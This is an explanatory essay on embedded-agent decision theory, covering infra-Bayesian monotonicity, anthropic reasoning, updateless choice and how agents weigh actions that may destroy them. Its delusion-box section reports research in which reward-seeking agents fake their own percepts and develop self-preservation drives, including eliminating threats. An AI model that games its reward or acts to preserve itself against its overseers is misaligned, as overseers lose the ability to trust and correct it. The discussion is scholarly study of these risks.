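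Another answer is that the universe has room for a limited number of computations, so running one means not running another. An agent that valued only happy lives would then avoid creating miserable ones, because they would take room from happy ones. This explains why someone would prefer a happy life to a miserable one, but not why they would prefer no life to a miserable one if those were the only options.

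A third answer is that the agent has never died before, so it can't be sure what will follow. If it gives some probability to an afterlife, death is a gamble and no longer the worst case. A person who prefers death to torture may not fully believe that death is the end. This fits Bering's finding that people who reject an afterlife sometimes talk as if the dead still had thoughts. But someone who refuses treatment for a painful terminal illness need not be betting on an afterlife. Many such people would say they want the pain to stop and expect nothing else.

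One suggestion is that people are confused about hell, perhaps because nobody there would really be conscious. Kosoy and Appel also considered simply accepting the monotonicity principle. They argued that an AI that learned its user's values and made them monotonic would probably still serve the user well, because it would rarely have to choose between the end of everything and something worse.

A forum post, *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, rejects this kind of reassurance. In its example, the agent can get a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing him for a hundred years. The agent assumes the worst about whatever it hasn't observed, so it assumes that the insides of quarks are already full of exact copies of this torture, and one more copy hardly matters. It also assumes there are no ice creams there, because that would be good news. The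 child's ice cream therefore still counts as a gain, and the agent accepts the deal.

The post argues that this conclusion doesn't require physicalism, because it follows from worst-case reasoning and the plausible idea that torturing a thousand identical copies of someone is less than a thousand times as bad as torturing one. Kosoy replied that the conclusion also requires assuming that anything might be running somewhere. Physicalism makes this assumption because it gives hypotheses neat mathematical properties when the agent moves to a more detailed description. She suspects these properties are important for learning, but does not know whether they are necessary.

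Another commenter objected to the worst-case rule itself, arguing that random changes make most things worse but would improve a minefield left over from a war. The commenter proposed giving a thoroughly scrambled world a value of zero and having the agent expect unknown forces to push the world towards that state rather than towards the worst possible one.

### Dropping the requirement

A later version of the theory lets the agent be certain that a program is not running. Ogren described it in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), crediting the mathematics to Kosoy. This version replaces the original transform with a "conservative" one, which starts from the possibilities where α is as large as possible. With the dark lamp, only the set containing 00 and 01 remains, so the world runs P and does not run Q. Roughly, a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason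 why it must.

A hypothesis must also satisfy two consistency rules. The true list must be one that α leaves open, and the hypothesis must allow any list that α leaves open to be the true one. An agent therefore can't be certain that 7 times 9 is 63 in a world where nothing computes it, whether on a calculator or by laying out objects in a 7-by-9 grid. The rules also imply that if P's output determines whether Q runs, then P must run too.

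Without the requirement, an agent can have the losses in the middle column of the table above and prefer no experience to a red room. Selfish agents also no longer have to care only about their best-off version. The change helps with modelling absence because "the world runs me on no input" can now be a definite part of a hypothesis, whereas the original theory could only leave it open.

The drawback of the conservative transform is that narrowing a hypothesis can introduce a new possibility, when it should only remove them. In the rock example, suppose the agent knows nothing about P's output or how it relates to the rock. The conservative transform implies that the rock is definitely not running P, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from complete ignorance. If the agent then adds the fact that P outputs 1, the transform implies that the rock is definitely running P, a possibility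 that the broader hypothesis excluded. The original transform includes both possibilities from the start.

### What remains to be proved

Later work has also applied the theory to quantum mechanics. Kosoy told Filan that each measurable quantity could have a definite value, with the usual quantum probabilities for each one separately but no probabilities for how they are correlated. She thought this would settle what happens to someone who takes the place of Schrödinger's cat, although she had worked out the full proof only for simple special cases. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* develops the approach with examples and theorems, but calls the framework "still somewhat tentative". Several of its proofs rely on the monotonicity principle, so it is unclear how much of the paper carries over to the newer version of the theory.

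Ogren thinks the biggest gap is the missing theory of learning. Nobody has yet proved how well a physicalist agent would do as it gains experience. Kosoy has proposed concentrating on how such an agent learns mathematics, because learning about the physical world can involve traps, from which the agent can never recover.

She also thinks that part of the monotonicity principle still holds as a fact about learning. An agent can find out that a program is running, but it can never become confident through experience that a program isn't running, because it might always have missed something. So under the newer version, an agent can start with a hypothesis in which the world never runs the agent's program, but it couldn't learn from experience that the hypothesis was true.

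## Can worlds in which the agent never exists matter to its beliefs or choices?

An agent that has observed anything knows that it exists, so it seems it should assign zero probability to a world in which it never exists. In the toy world of four cells, an agent that knows it is A might start with a 3.2% probability of never having existed. Its first percept reduces this to zero, and the agent spreads the 3.2% over the remaining histories.

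This argument is sound, but only for the agent's beliefs after its first percept. As Kaplan showed, "I exist" is true whenever anyone says it, so an agent that is certain of it can't be wrong. Worlds without the agent may still affect its updated beliefs through the prior, and they may affect its choices if it doesn't choose by those beliefs.

### How an empty world can change a belief

Suppose the agent initially assigns 50% probability to each of two theories about planets like its own. Under the first theory, every such planet produces one observer, while under the second, only one in ten does.

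| Theory and world | Before the agent takes its existence into account | After |
|---|---|---|
| Planets always produce an observer | 50% | 91% |
| They rarely do, but this one did | 5% | 9% |
| They rarely do, and this one didn't | 45% | 0% |

The empty world ends up with zero probability, but it still affects how likely the agent thinks each theory is. The second theory falls from 50% to 9% because most of its probability was in that world. As with survival, rescaling within each theory separately would have left both at 50%.

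Armstrong (2021), in *SIA is basically just Bayesian updating on existence*, gives the general rule. If theory T_i has a prior of p_i and gives the agent a probability q_i of existing, then

$$P(T_i \mid \text{I exist}) = \frac{p_i\, q_i}{\sum_j p_j\, q_j}$$

This is ordinary Bayesian updating. Armstrong points out that an outside observer who learned of the agent's existence would make the same update, as long as the agent has no exact duplicates.

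### Whose prior is it?

A probability is usually someone's degree of belief, and it is hard to say who could have held the 45%. The Sleeping Beauty problem avoids this difficulty because Beauty exists before the coin is tossed. Experimenters put her to sleep on Sunday and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with a drug in between that makes her forget the first waking. When she wakes up and wonders how the coin landed, she can at least start from what she believed on Sunday. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) also describes a variant called the incubator, in which the coin toss determines whether a machine creates one person or two. These people did not exist before the toss, so they have no earlier beliefs to start from.

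Armstrong treats the prior as the judgement of an "outsider", who either doesn't exist in any of the worlds or doesn't use their own existence as evidence. The second kind of outsider is easier to make sense of. An agent can ask what it would believe if it didn't count its own existence as evidence, just as a juror can set aside a confession that the judge has excluded. If the agent is a machine, a real person may also have held the prior, namely the designer, who chose it and might never have built the machine.

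An imaginary outsider's conclusions also depend on how it learns that the agent exists. Suppose a messenger picks one possible person at random, looks for that person in the finished world and finds them. The outsider should then favour worlds with many people, because those worlds were more likely to include the person picked. If the messenger only checks whether anybody is there, a "yes" rules out the empty world but gives the outsider no reason to favour many people over one. Neither case quite matches the agent's own position, because the messenger could have come back with a "no", while the agent could not have found that it didn't exist.

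### Nobody, one observer or ten

The two messengers correspond roughly to the two best-known rules for reasoning from one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, the agent keeps the outsider's probabilities for each world it could be in, then treats itself as a random pick from that world's observers. Under the self-indication assumption, it treats itself as a random pick from all the observers who might exist.

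Suppose three possible worlds are equally likely in advance, one with no observers, one with a single observer and one with ten. All the observers wake up in identical rooms with identical memories.

| World | Prior | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|---|
| No observers | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| One observer | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/11 |
| Ten observers | 1/3 | 1/2 | 10/11 |

Both rules give the empty world a probability of zero, but for different reasons. Self-indication multiplies each world's prior by its number of observers and then rescales, so the empty world gets a third times zero. Self-sampling excludes the empty world because the agent couldn't be in it, and otherwise doesn't use the number of observers here. The other two worlds then split the empty world's third equally. So under self-sampling, reducing a world's population from ten doesn't change its probability unless no observers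 are left, in which case the probability falls to zero.

This jump looks less arbitrary in the version that the philosopher Nick Bostrom develops in *Observation Selection Theory*. He divides observers' lives into short "observer-moments" and calculates the probability of a hypothesis h, given evidence e, by adding up one term for each possible observer-moment σ at which both are true:

$$P(h \mid e) \;\propto\; \sum_{\sigma} \frac{P(w_\sigma)}{N_\sigma}$$

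Here w_σ is the world that contains σ, and N_σ is the number of observer-moments in that world that belong in the same group as σ. If each observer has one moment, the world with ten observers contributes ten terms of 1/30 and the world with one observer contributes one term of 1/3, so each world contributes 1/3 in total. The empty world contributes no terms, so it needs no separate rule.

Counting cases would not settle the dispute. If an experimenter could create 300 worlds, about 100 of each kind, there would be about 1,100 observers, of whom 1,000 would be in crowded worlds, which gives the 10/11. But of the 200 worlds with anybody in them, half would be crowded, which gives the 1/2. Armstrong makes the same point about Sleeping Beauty, and concludes that frequencies can't decide between the rules because one first has to choose whether to count people or trials. The 100 empty worlds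 drop out of both calculations.

Each rule has an awkward consequence. Suppose physicists have two equally good theories, and one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. Under self-indication, the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely, so a philosopher could tell the physicists not to bother with an experiment to decide between the theories. Bostrom finds this presumptuous and rejects the rule.

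Self-sampling depends on the choice of group, usually called the reference class. In Bostrom's version of the incubator, the machine makes either one person with a black beard, or two people, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. Everyone starts in the dark and, under self-sampling, considers the two outcomes equally likely. When the lights come on, someone who finds a black beard should assign a probability of 2/3 to being alone if all the observer-moments belong in one class, but only 1/2 if those who know they have a black beard form a class of their own. Bostrom allows some freedom in choosing the class, but he rejects the narrowest one, which contains only moments the agent can't tell apart from its own. With that class, an agent in a very large universe could hardly learn anything about physics, because almost any theory would imply that somebody, perhaps a deluded brain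 formed by chance, was seeing what the agent sees.

*Observation Selection Theory Applied* uses the theory to examine when one's existence is evidence for many universes. Suppose a constant of nature could have taken any of 1,000 values, and only one of them allows life. A single universe would have had a one in 1,000 chance of containing anybody. If there is a universe for each value, somebody was certain to exist, so our existence favours many universes over one by 1,000 to 1.

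But if all 1,000 values allow life, and we measure ours as number 417, the many-universes hypothesis loses its advantage. A single universe had a one in 1,000 chance of having that value, and with many universes only one observer in 1,000 sees it, assuming that the universes have equal populations and that all their observers are in our reference class. The evidence favours many universes only when most of the values a single universe could have had would have left it without observers.

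### Keeping the empty world in the calculation

Armstrong suggests looking for the right decision instead of the right probability. Suppose that each observer in the three worlds can buy a ticket that pays $1 if there are ten observers. Since the observers are identical, they will all make the same choice. If they care about everyone's total winnings, they should pay up to 10/11 of a dollar, because there are ten winners in one world for each loser in the other. If they care about the average, they should pay up to 50 cents. These prices match the probabilities from the two rules, and what the observers value determines which price is right for them. Nobody buys a ticket in the empty world, so that world doesn't affect either price.

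Updateless choice extends this approach to decisions in general. According to the wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, the best agent is the one whose policy looks best from its prior. In the form given by McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent works out for every policy f

$$EU(f) = \sum_{E} M(f,E)\, U(E)$$

where E is a way that everything might turn out, M(f, E) is its probability if the agent follows f, and U(E) is its value. The agent does this before it receives any input. Afterwards it only has to look up what the best policy prescribes.

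The usual motivation is a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. In Wei Dai's version, the agent starts with $100, so a policy of paying leaves it with $5,050 on average, compared with $100 for refusing. An agent that updates on seeing heads gives tails zero probability, so it keeps its money. An updateless agent pays, because it still counts the tails world in its calculation even though it knows the coin landed heads.

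An updateless agent never discards worlds that don't contain it either, but they usually make no difference to its choices. Suppose such an agent cares about forests and must choose between planting trees and digging for ore. It considers the same three worlds as before, with copies of itself as the observers.

| World | Prior | Value if the policy is to plant | Value if the policy is to dig |
|---|---|---|---|
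| The agent never exists | 1/3 | 30 | 30 |
| One copy of the agent | 1/3 | 6 | 9 |
| Ten copies of the agent | 1/3 | 60 | 30 |
| Expected value | | 32 | 23 |

The first row adds 10 to both totals. If the forest in the empty world burned down and its value fell to zero, the totals would be 22 and 13, and planting would still be ahead by 9. If the agent deleted the row and rescaled the others, the totals would be 33 and 19.5. The gap would be wider but the order would be the same. In general, if p₀ is the prior of the empty world and c is its value,

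$$EU(f) = p_0\, c + \sum_{w \ne 0} p_w\, U(w, f)$$

and the first term is the same for every policy. An updateless agent can therefore give a world without itself a third of its prior for ever and act exactly as if it had given it none.

This relies on valuing each world separately and adding up the values. If the agent instead judged every policy by its worst case, and the empty world was worse than the others whatever the agent did, all its policies would tie. The value of one world may also depend on what happens in another. Wei Dai is open to the idea that every mathematical structure is real, so that an agent might have preferences about all of them together. For example, an agent that wanted a certain orchid to grow in at least one world would have no reason to plant it if it already grew in the empty one.

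### Worlds as programs that never call the agent

Wei Dai first described updateless choice in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which models the agent as a program, S. S takes everything the agent remembers and observes as an input, X, and returns a decision. A world is a larger program that may call S as a subroutine, as a payroll program might call a routine for calculating tax. The agent has a list of the world programs it cares about. To choose an output for X, it works out how each of those programs would run for each output S could return, and picks the output whose results it likes best.

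For example, one program calls S with input X and plants a tree if the answer is "plant". A second calls a rewritten version of S that always gives the same answers as S, so the agent's choice determines what happens there too. A third simulates a lifeless planet and never calls S or anything that depends on it. The agent may care a lot about the lifeless planet, but that program runs the same way whatever S returns, so it adds the same amount to the value of every output.

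According to Wei Dai's post, the agent can "safely ignore" a program like the third, and does not need to set its probability to zero and rescale the rest. The same applies to a program that calls S only with inputs other than X, as long as nothing else in the program depends on what S returns for X. For example, an agent deciding what to do at noon can ignore a world in which it broke down at eleven.

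A program can depend on S even if it never calls S. In the tails world of the mugging, Omega never asks for the $100, but it has to work out what S would have answered, so what it pays the agent still depends on S. A world in which the agent never exists could depend on S in the same way if somebody there had predicted what the agent would do.

### A creator who predicts

This case is a variation on Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor offers an agent a closed box and an open box containing $1,000. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. Defenders of causal decision theory, who judge an action by what it can bring about, take both boxes because the contents are already fixed. Others take only the closed box. The wiki entry *Newcomb's Problem* gives the reasoning of functional decision theory, a close relative of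 updateless choice: the predictor must have modelled how the agent decides, so whatever the agent decides, the model decided too.

In *You're in Newcomb's Box*, a forum post by HonoreDB, the prize is existence. A god called Prometheus had blueprints for many possible people and created only those he guessed would refuse some extra money if offered it. Omega now tells you this and offers you the money.

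In HonoreDB's version, the sum was $100 and Prometheus was simply a very good predictor. Suppose instead that the money is worth 1,000 to you, existing is worth 1,000,000, never existing is worth 0, and Prometheus predicts correctly 99% of the time.

| Policy | Chance that Prometheus creates you | Value if he does | Value judged from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline the money | 99% | 1,000,000 | 990,000 |
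| Take the money | 1% | 1,001,000 | 10,010 |

The world without you no longer adds the same amount to both policies, because its probability is 1% under one and 99% under the other. An updateless agent therefore declines. With these values, it would decline even if Prometheus were right only slightly more than half the time. With 99% accuracy, it would decline as long as existing were worth more than about 10.

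### Taking the money

The case for taking the money is that you already exist. Prometheus has already made his guess, and whatever it was, you will have $1,000 more if you take the money. HonoreDB compared this reasoning to a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where you can see that the $1,000,000 is there before you choose. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz notes that evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box in the original problem but both boxes when they are transparent. An evidential reasoner treats its choice as evidence about what is in the box, and its choice adds no evidence when it can already see the contents.

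If one compares people, those who take the money also do better than those who decline. Suppose Prometheus has 10,000 blueprints of each kind. He creates about 100 takers, who each get an extra 1,000, and 9,900 decliners, who get nothing extra. The decliners do better only if one compares blueprints. Wolfgang Schwarz similarly argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that whether an agent "does better" by following functional decision theory depends on how one measures success.

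Declining to update on one's own existence can also require a large sacrifice. A commenter called ArisKatsaris imagined a Prometheus who creates only people he expects to choose horrible self-mutilation over a million dollars. If a mutilated life is still much better than never existing, an agent that reasons from its prior would choose the mutilation. ArisKatsaris would take the million dollars, and accepted that thousands of other people who chose otherwise would exist.

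In a more ordinary example from Schwarz, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and used functional decision theory. If that theory recommended against having children, the man would probably never have existed. He values existing, even miserably, so the theory recommends that he have children. A causal reasoner in his place would not have children and would have a much better life.

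### Declining it

The main reason to decline Prometheus's money is that agents who reason this way get to exist. Anyone who pays Omega in the mugging already accepts that a world can count in a decision after the evidence has ruled it out, and it would be odd to make an exception for the world that matters most to them. Declining also has an advantage over taking one box when the boxes are transparent, since that policy can require you to leave $1,000 behind even when you see that the other box is empty. Nobody has to decline Prometheus's money after learning that he didn't create them, because they wouldn't exist to learn it.

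However, people often argue for paying Omega on the grounds that you would have promised to pay if someone had asked you before the toss. Armstrong similarly supposes that an agent can commit itself in advance to a later decision. Before Prometheus chose, you didn't exist, so you couldn't have promised anything. One commenter makes a similar point by noting that embryos can't think. An updateless agent must therefore act on a commitment it never made, using a prior it never held.

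This is less of a problem for a machine, because its designer could have built the policy into it. HonoreDB remarked that the argument might offer a way to make an AI want to fulfil its creators' intentions, because the AI would know that they would build it only if they expected it to fulfil them.

### Is never existing a loss?

Another objection to the 1,000,000 in the calculation is that if Prometheus files your blueprint away, nobody exists to suffer. ArisKatsaris argued that one can reward or punish only people who exist, so an offer to a non-existent person is "a sucker's bait". HonoreDB had expected some readers to feel this way, and to mind the idea of ceasing to exist but not of never having existed. If the two worlds are equally good apart from the money, taking it is worth 1% of 1,000, or 10, more than declining, so the updateless agent should take it too.

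The objection shows that never existing harms nobody, but an agent may have other reasons to prefer a world that contains it. Parents can be glad that their child exists without thinking that they rescued the child from anything. Armstrong describes agents that care only about a cause, such as making paperclips, and not about their own lives. The tree-planting agent could value its existence at 1,000,000 solely because the world would have fewer trees without it, and so decline the money. But if Prometheus would have created another tree-planter in its place, its existence adds no trees and it should take the money.

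### Perhaps you are the prediction

Another reply doesn't require the agent to give any weight to a world it knows to be unreal. Prometheus might make his guess by simulating the person in the blueprint and offering the simulated person the money. If the simulation is good enough, you can't tell whether you are the real person or the simulated one. If you are the simulated one, Prometheus hasn't yet decided whether to create the real person, and your answer will help determine his decision.

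This changes the case even for a causal reasoner. If you are the simulation, declining raises the real person's chance of being created from 1% to 99%, which is worth about 980,000 if you care about their existence as much as your own. If you are real, you lose 1,000 by declining. Declining is therefore better if you think there is more than about a one in 1,000 chance that you are the simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines more generally whether a causal reasoner could reach the policy that looks best in advance by changing its beliefs about its own location.

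When someone raised the simulation with ArisKatsaris, he agreed that it gave many people a reason to decline, though he wouldn't mind if Prometheus switched his own simulation off. A simulated agent that cares only about itself would have no reason to care whether the real person is created.

The reply also depends on how Prometheus predicts. In the second half of his post, HonoreDB replaced Prometheus with evolution, which "created" you because your ancestors had children, and asked whether you should therefore have as many children as possible. He found the conclusion repugnant and asked readers to refute it. The best answer in the comments was that evolution doesn't predict anything. Your ancestors had children before you decided anything, and nothing in the process resembled your reasoning about whether to have children. Your choice may be evidence about the genes they passed on, but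 you already know that those genes led to you.

If Prometheus did model your decision, it is less clear that you don't exist in the world where he rejects you. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a world runs a program if the program's output makes a difference there. By that standard, you existed in Prometheus's head, because what he creates depends on your output. This dependence is so strong that the theory allows at most a 1% chance that the world isn't running your program, even though someone who takes the money has a 99% chance of never being created.

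## How should an agent weigh an action that may end it?

Many agents will face actions that may destroy them. Suppose a robot is building a bridge to a village that has no other road. The last span will lock into place only if something props it up from below for a minute, and only the robot can do this. If the robot holds up the span, the weight will crush the robot, but the bridge will stand for decades. If it walks away, the span will fall into the river and the robot can move on to smaller jobs.

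The robot has to estimate how likely the weight is to destroy it and decide how good or bad a future without it would be. The probability depends on the steel and the strength of the robot's frame, while the value depends on the robot's goals. If the robot refuses to go near the span, its engineers can't tell from the refusal alone whether it has overestimated the danger or has judged the danger correctly and strongly wants to avoid being destroyed. Better measurements would correct a wrong estimate, but they wouldn't change what the robot wants.

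AIXI blurs this distinction, because the range of its rewards determines whether it avoids death or seeks it.

### Goals about percepts and goals about the world

An agent with a percept-based goal cares about what it observes. Suppose the robot earns 100 when its camera shows a finished bridge and 1 for each smaller job it sees itself complete. If it walks away, it can complete ten more of these jobs and earn 10. Holding the span earns it nothing, because the span crushes the camera before the bridge is finished.

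An agent with a world-based goal cares about what happens, whether or not it is there to observe it. Suppose the robot wants the village to have a bridge, and values the bridge at 100 and each of its ten other jobs at 1. Holding the span is then worth 100, and walking away is still worth 10. The two robots can agree about the steel, the village and their own end, and still act differently because their goals differ.

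The robot with the world-based goal has to predict what the village will be like after the robot is gone, and judge those later years by the goal it has now. If it reasoned that a crushed robot wants nothing, it would walk away. Agents that can rewrite their own goals face a similar choice between judging the future by their current goals and judging it by their later ones. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, 2016) concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent anticipates the consequences of the changes and evaluates the future with its current utility function.

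A drawback of world-based goals is that the agent may never discover its mistakes. If the robot has misjudged the steel and the bridge collapses a week later, it will have died for nothing and will never find out. An agent that cares only about its percepts at least receives what it is working for.

### Four agents with something to lose

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) compares what happens to four agents modelled on AIXI when they become mortal. Ring and Orseau began with immortal versions and gave each one a "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its percepts before it receives them. The box represents any way an agent could fake its percepts, such as holding a photograph of a finished bridge in front of its camera.

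| Agent | What it wants | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | High rewards in its percepts | Yes, to give itself the highest reward at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a goal, as soon as possible | Yes, to show itself those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next percept | Yes, to make its percepts predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Percepts that rule out as many hypotheses as possible | Not consistently, because percepts it wrote itself teach it little |

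The reward-seeking agent will start using the box before it is certain that the box exists. If it expects to earn 0.5 per step without the box and the maximum is 1, it will start by the time it is two-thirds sure.

Ring and Orseau then made the agents mortal by storing each agent's program where the environment could overwrite it. For comparison, they added a survival agent, which earns 1 whenever its program is intact and 0 otherwise. In a simplified case, the only possible damage turns an agent into a "simpleton" that repeats one action forever and earns nothing. If a reward-seeking agent knows its environment, it will set the box to a reward of 1, and from then on it earns 1 exactly when its program is intact. Its best policy is therefore the same as the survival agent's. It can also keep watching for threats, because it has to fake only the reward, not its other percepts.

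The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have a harder time, because they must replace what they see. A goal-seeking agent might first look for somewhere safe to use the box, which could mean hiding from threats, negotiating with them or eliminating them. A prediction-seeking agent has to choose between blinding itself to danger and watching a world it often predicts wrongly. The knowledge-seeking agent also tries to stay intact, because it must keep choosing informative actions, but survival alone doesn't satisfy it.

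Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI. Such an agent still wouldn't build the village a bridge that would crush it, because it would learn nothing from doing so. Their comparison is mostly informal, and the exact match with the survival agent holds only in the simplified case. But it shows that an agent can end up devoted to survival without anyone giving it that goal. A robot that wants the villagers to have a bridge has no use for the box, because the box can only show the robot a bridge, and the villagers would still not have one.

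### When danger looks like impatience

Suppose the robot walks away and finds steady work that gives it a reward of 1 per step. Like most agents in this literature, it discounts future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, each step's reward counts for 1% less than the one before. If the robot could work forever, its total discounted reward would be 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100.

Now suppose that after each step there is a 1% chance of a fatal accident, and that being dead is worth 0. The robot earns the reward t steps ahead only if it survives that long, which has a probability of 0.99ᵗ. With γ for the discount factor, p for the risk and r for the reward, the total is

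$$V = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (1-p)^t\, r = \frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-p)} = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.99} \approx 50$$

An immortal robot with a discount factor of 0.9801 would get the same total and make the same choices. So nobody could tell from a robot's choices whether it was in constant danger or just impatient.

This works only if the risk is the same at every step and for every action. If some jobs are more dangerous than others, the robot needs a different discount for each one. If it doesn't know how large the risk is, its discount also has to change over time. Its estimate of the risk falls the longer it survives, so it discounts the near future steeply and the distant future much less.

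The comparison with impatience also fails if death isn't worth 0. Let D be the value of everything that follows the robot's death, judged from the moment it dies. The value of the robot's position is its reward now plus the discounted value of what comes next:

$$V = r + \gamma\,[(1-p)V + pD] \quad\text{so}\quad V = \frac{r + \gamma p D}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

With the same numbers as before, this gives:

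| Value of what follows death (D) | Total with a 1% risk | Effect of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| −200 | −49 | Makes the robot's position worse than nothing |
| 0 | 50 | Halves the total |
| 100 | 100 | None |
| 200 | 150 | Raises the total by half |

Discounting shrinks rewards but never makes them negative, so no discount factor can turn an endless series of positive rewards into −49. If what follows the robot's death is worth 100, the same as working for ever, the robot has no reason to avoid accidents, and at any higher value it should try to have one.

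For a world-based goal, D also depends on how the robot dies. If the span crushes it, the village gets a bridge, but if it dies in a random accident on the way to the site, the village doesn't. A single "value of death" makes sense only for an agent that doesn't care what its death achieves.

### Epicurus and Nagel

Philosophers have long disagreed about how bad death is for the one who dies. Epicurus argued in his *Letter to Menoeceus*, around 300 BC, that it isn't bad at all. He thought that everything good or bad for us consists in sensation, which death ends. He also argued that death can't harm us while we exist, because it hasn't come yet, or afterwards, because we no longer exist.

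To follow Epicurus, a robot would have to stop treating a life as worse just because it is shorter. Epicurus compared the wise person to a diner who chooses the tastiest food over the largest portion. Setting D to 0 is not enough, because the robot with D at 0 lost half its total to a 1% risk, so it would go to great lengths to avoid accidents.

Thomas Nagel replied in his essay "Death" (1970) that death is bad because it deprives people of the good things they would otherwise have had. He denied that something must be unpleasant to be a misfortune. A man whose friends betray him behind his back is unfortunate even if he never finds out. An intelligent adult is also unfortunate if a brain injury reduces him to the state of a contented infant.

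On Nagel's view, the robot should measure its loss by comparing its death with the life it would otherwise have had. It loses almost nothing in an accident just before its battery fails for good, but could lose a total of 100 in the same accident on its first day. If its future would have been miserable, it loses nothing good by dying. A selfish agent under the original version of infra-Bayesian physicalism can't reach this last conclusion, because monotonicity makes death its worst outcome. An ordinary reward-maximising agent with D at 0 already follows Nagel's view, because it compares the totals of longer and shorter lives.

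The Roman poet Lucretius supported Epicurus by pointing out that nobody minds the ages before their birth. Nagel answered that a person could have died later but could not have been born much earlier, since that would have been someone else. This answer is less convincing for a robot. If its engineers left the finished machine in a crate for a year before switching it on, the same robot could have started a year earlier, so on Nagel's reasoning the delay deprived it of something too.

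Neither philosopher's argument settles what the robot should do about the bridge. If it cares about the village, it can still hold the bridge up, whether it agrees with Epicurus that being crushed would not harm it or with Nagel that it would lose ten pleasant jobs.

### Why trial and error fails

So far the robot has known how dangerous the span is. If it has to find out, it can't use trial and error, because that means changing its behaviour after seeing a result, and a fatal action leaves no robot to change. A robot that walks under a loose span and survives learns that the span held this time, but no robot can learn from being killed that it shouldn't have gone.

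Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two actions. In one world, the first action gives a reward of 1 at every step, while the second ends all reward forever. In the other world, the actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in must choose before it has any evidence, so whatever rule it follows, in at least one of the worlds it has at least a 50% chance of ending all reward with its first choice. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call a similar case the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

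Kosoy calls the state without rewards a trap. Regret, the usual measure of learning, is the difference between the reward an agent gets and the reward the best policy would have got. A trap is a state that makes regret grow in proportion to time, however well the agent behaves afterwards. Death is a trap under this definition, but so is being stuck in a pit with no way out, even if the agent's camera still works.

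Many proofs that an agent learns well assume that there are no traps, or that someone resets the agent after each attempt. Others compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its current state, so a robot lying disabled at the bottom of a river meets the standard because it has no better option left.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, showed that even this weak standard can be fatal. They studied agents that are certain, in any computable environment, to end up doing as well as is still possible from where they are. Their proof has three steps:

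1. Suppose the agent has tried some action a certain number of times and then stops trying it. There is a computable environment that matches everything so far, but in which one more try would bring the maximum reward for ever.
2. An agent with this guarantee can't ignore that environment. So it keeps returning to every course of action, as long as it keeps getting the opportunity.
3. If each return to some action carries at least a fixed chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving falls towards zero. With a 1% chance each time, it has less than a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 tries.

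The agent escapes destruction only if it permanently loses the opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues count this as incapacitation, because it would greatly reduce what an agent in the real world could do. They compare it to psychiatric hospitals having to keep pens away from some patients. Their theorem assumes that the real environment doesn't offer near-maximal rewards forever, but they say the result holds without this assumption for every existing agent with the guarantee.

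AIXI has no such guarantee, and here that may be an advantage. Cohen and colleagues describe a simpler Bayesian agent with a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and an alternative that gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 after that. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the step never comes. Trying the alternative once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If it tries again at step 100 and still gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the alternative will never give a reward. Another try is then no longer worth giving up the safe reward, so the agent stops trying, even though it might be wrong. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never find out.

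### Borrowed experience

The robot can still learn about fatal actions without dying, for example by watching what happens to other robots. To apply what it sees to itself, it needs hypotheses in which it is the same sort of thing as they are, which AIXI lacks. Even then, watching others can only teach it about dangers that someone has already met.

An agent can learn from an advisor without either of them dying. In Kosoy's scheme, the agent can let an advisor choose its action at any step and watch the result. The agent samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and works out the best action under that hypothesis. If any hypothesis it still takes seriously implies that the advisor would never take that action, the agent lets the advisor choose instead. Kosoy proves that the agent learns to do nearly as well as possible if the advisor never enters a trap and always has some minimum chance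 of picking the best action.

The proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions. Its bound on the share of value the agent loses shrinks with the fourth root of the planning horizon, so planning 10,000 times further ahead makes the bound only ten times smaller.

Real robots rarely meet exactly the same situation twice, so they also need to know when two situations are similar enough to treat alike. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an agent that doesn't constantly ask its mentor for help is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The agent can do better if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that the agent could learn in a world without catastrophes.

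Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend this to agents that also have to earn rewards. They assume that what an agent learns in one situation applies to similar ones, but less reliably as the situations grow less alike. The agent eventually performs nearly as well as its mentor while asking for help less often over time. However, the bound on its average regret shrinks very slowly when situations can differ in many ways. With ten dimensions of difference, halving the bound takes about four million times as many steps.

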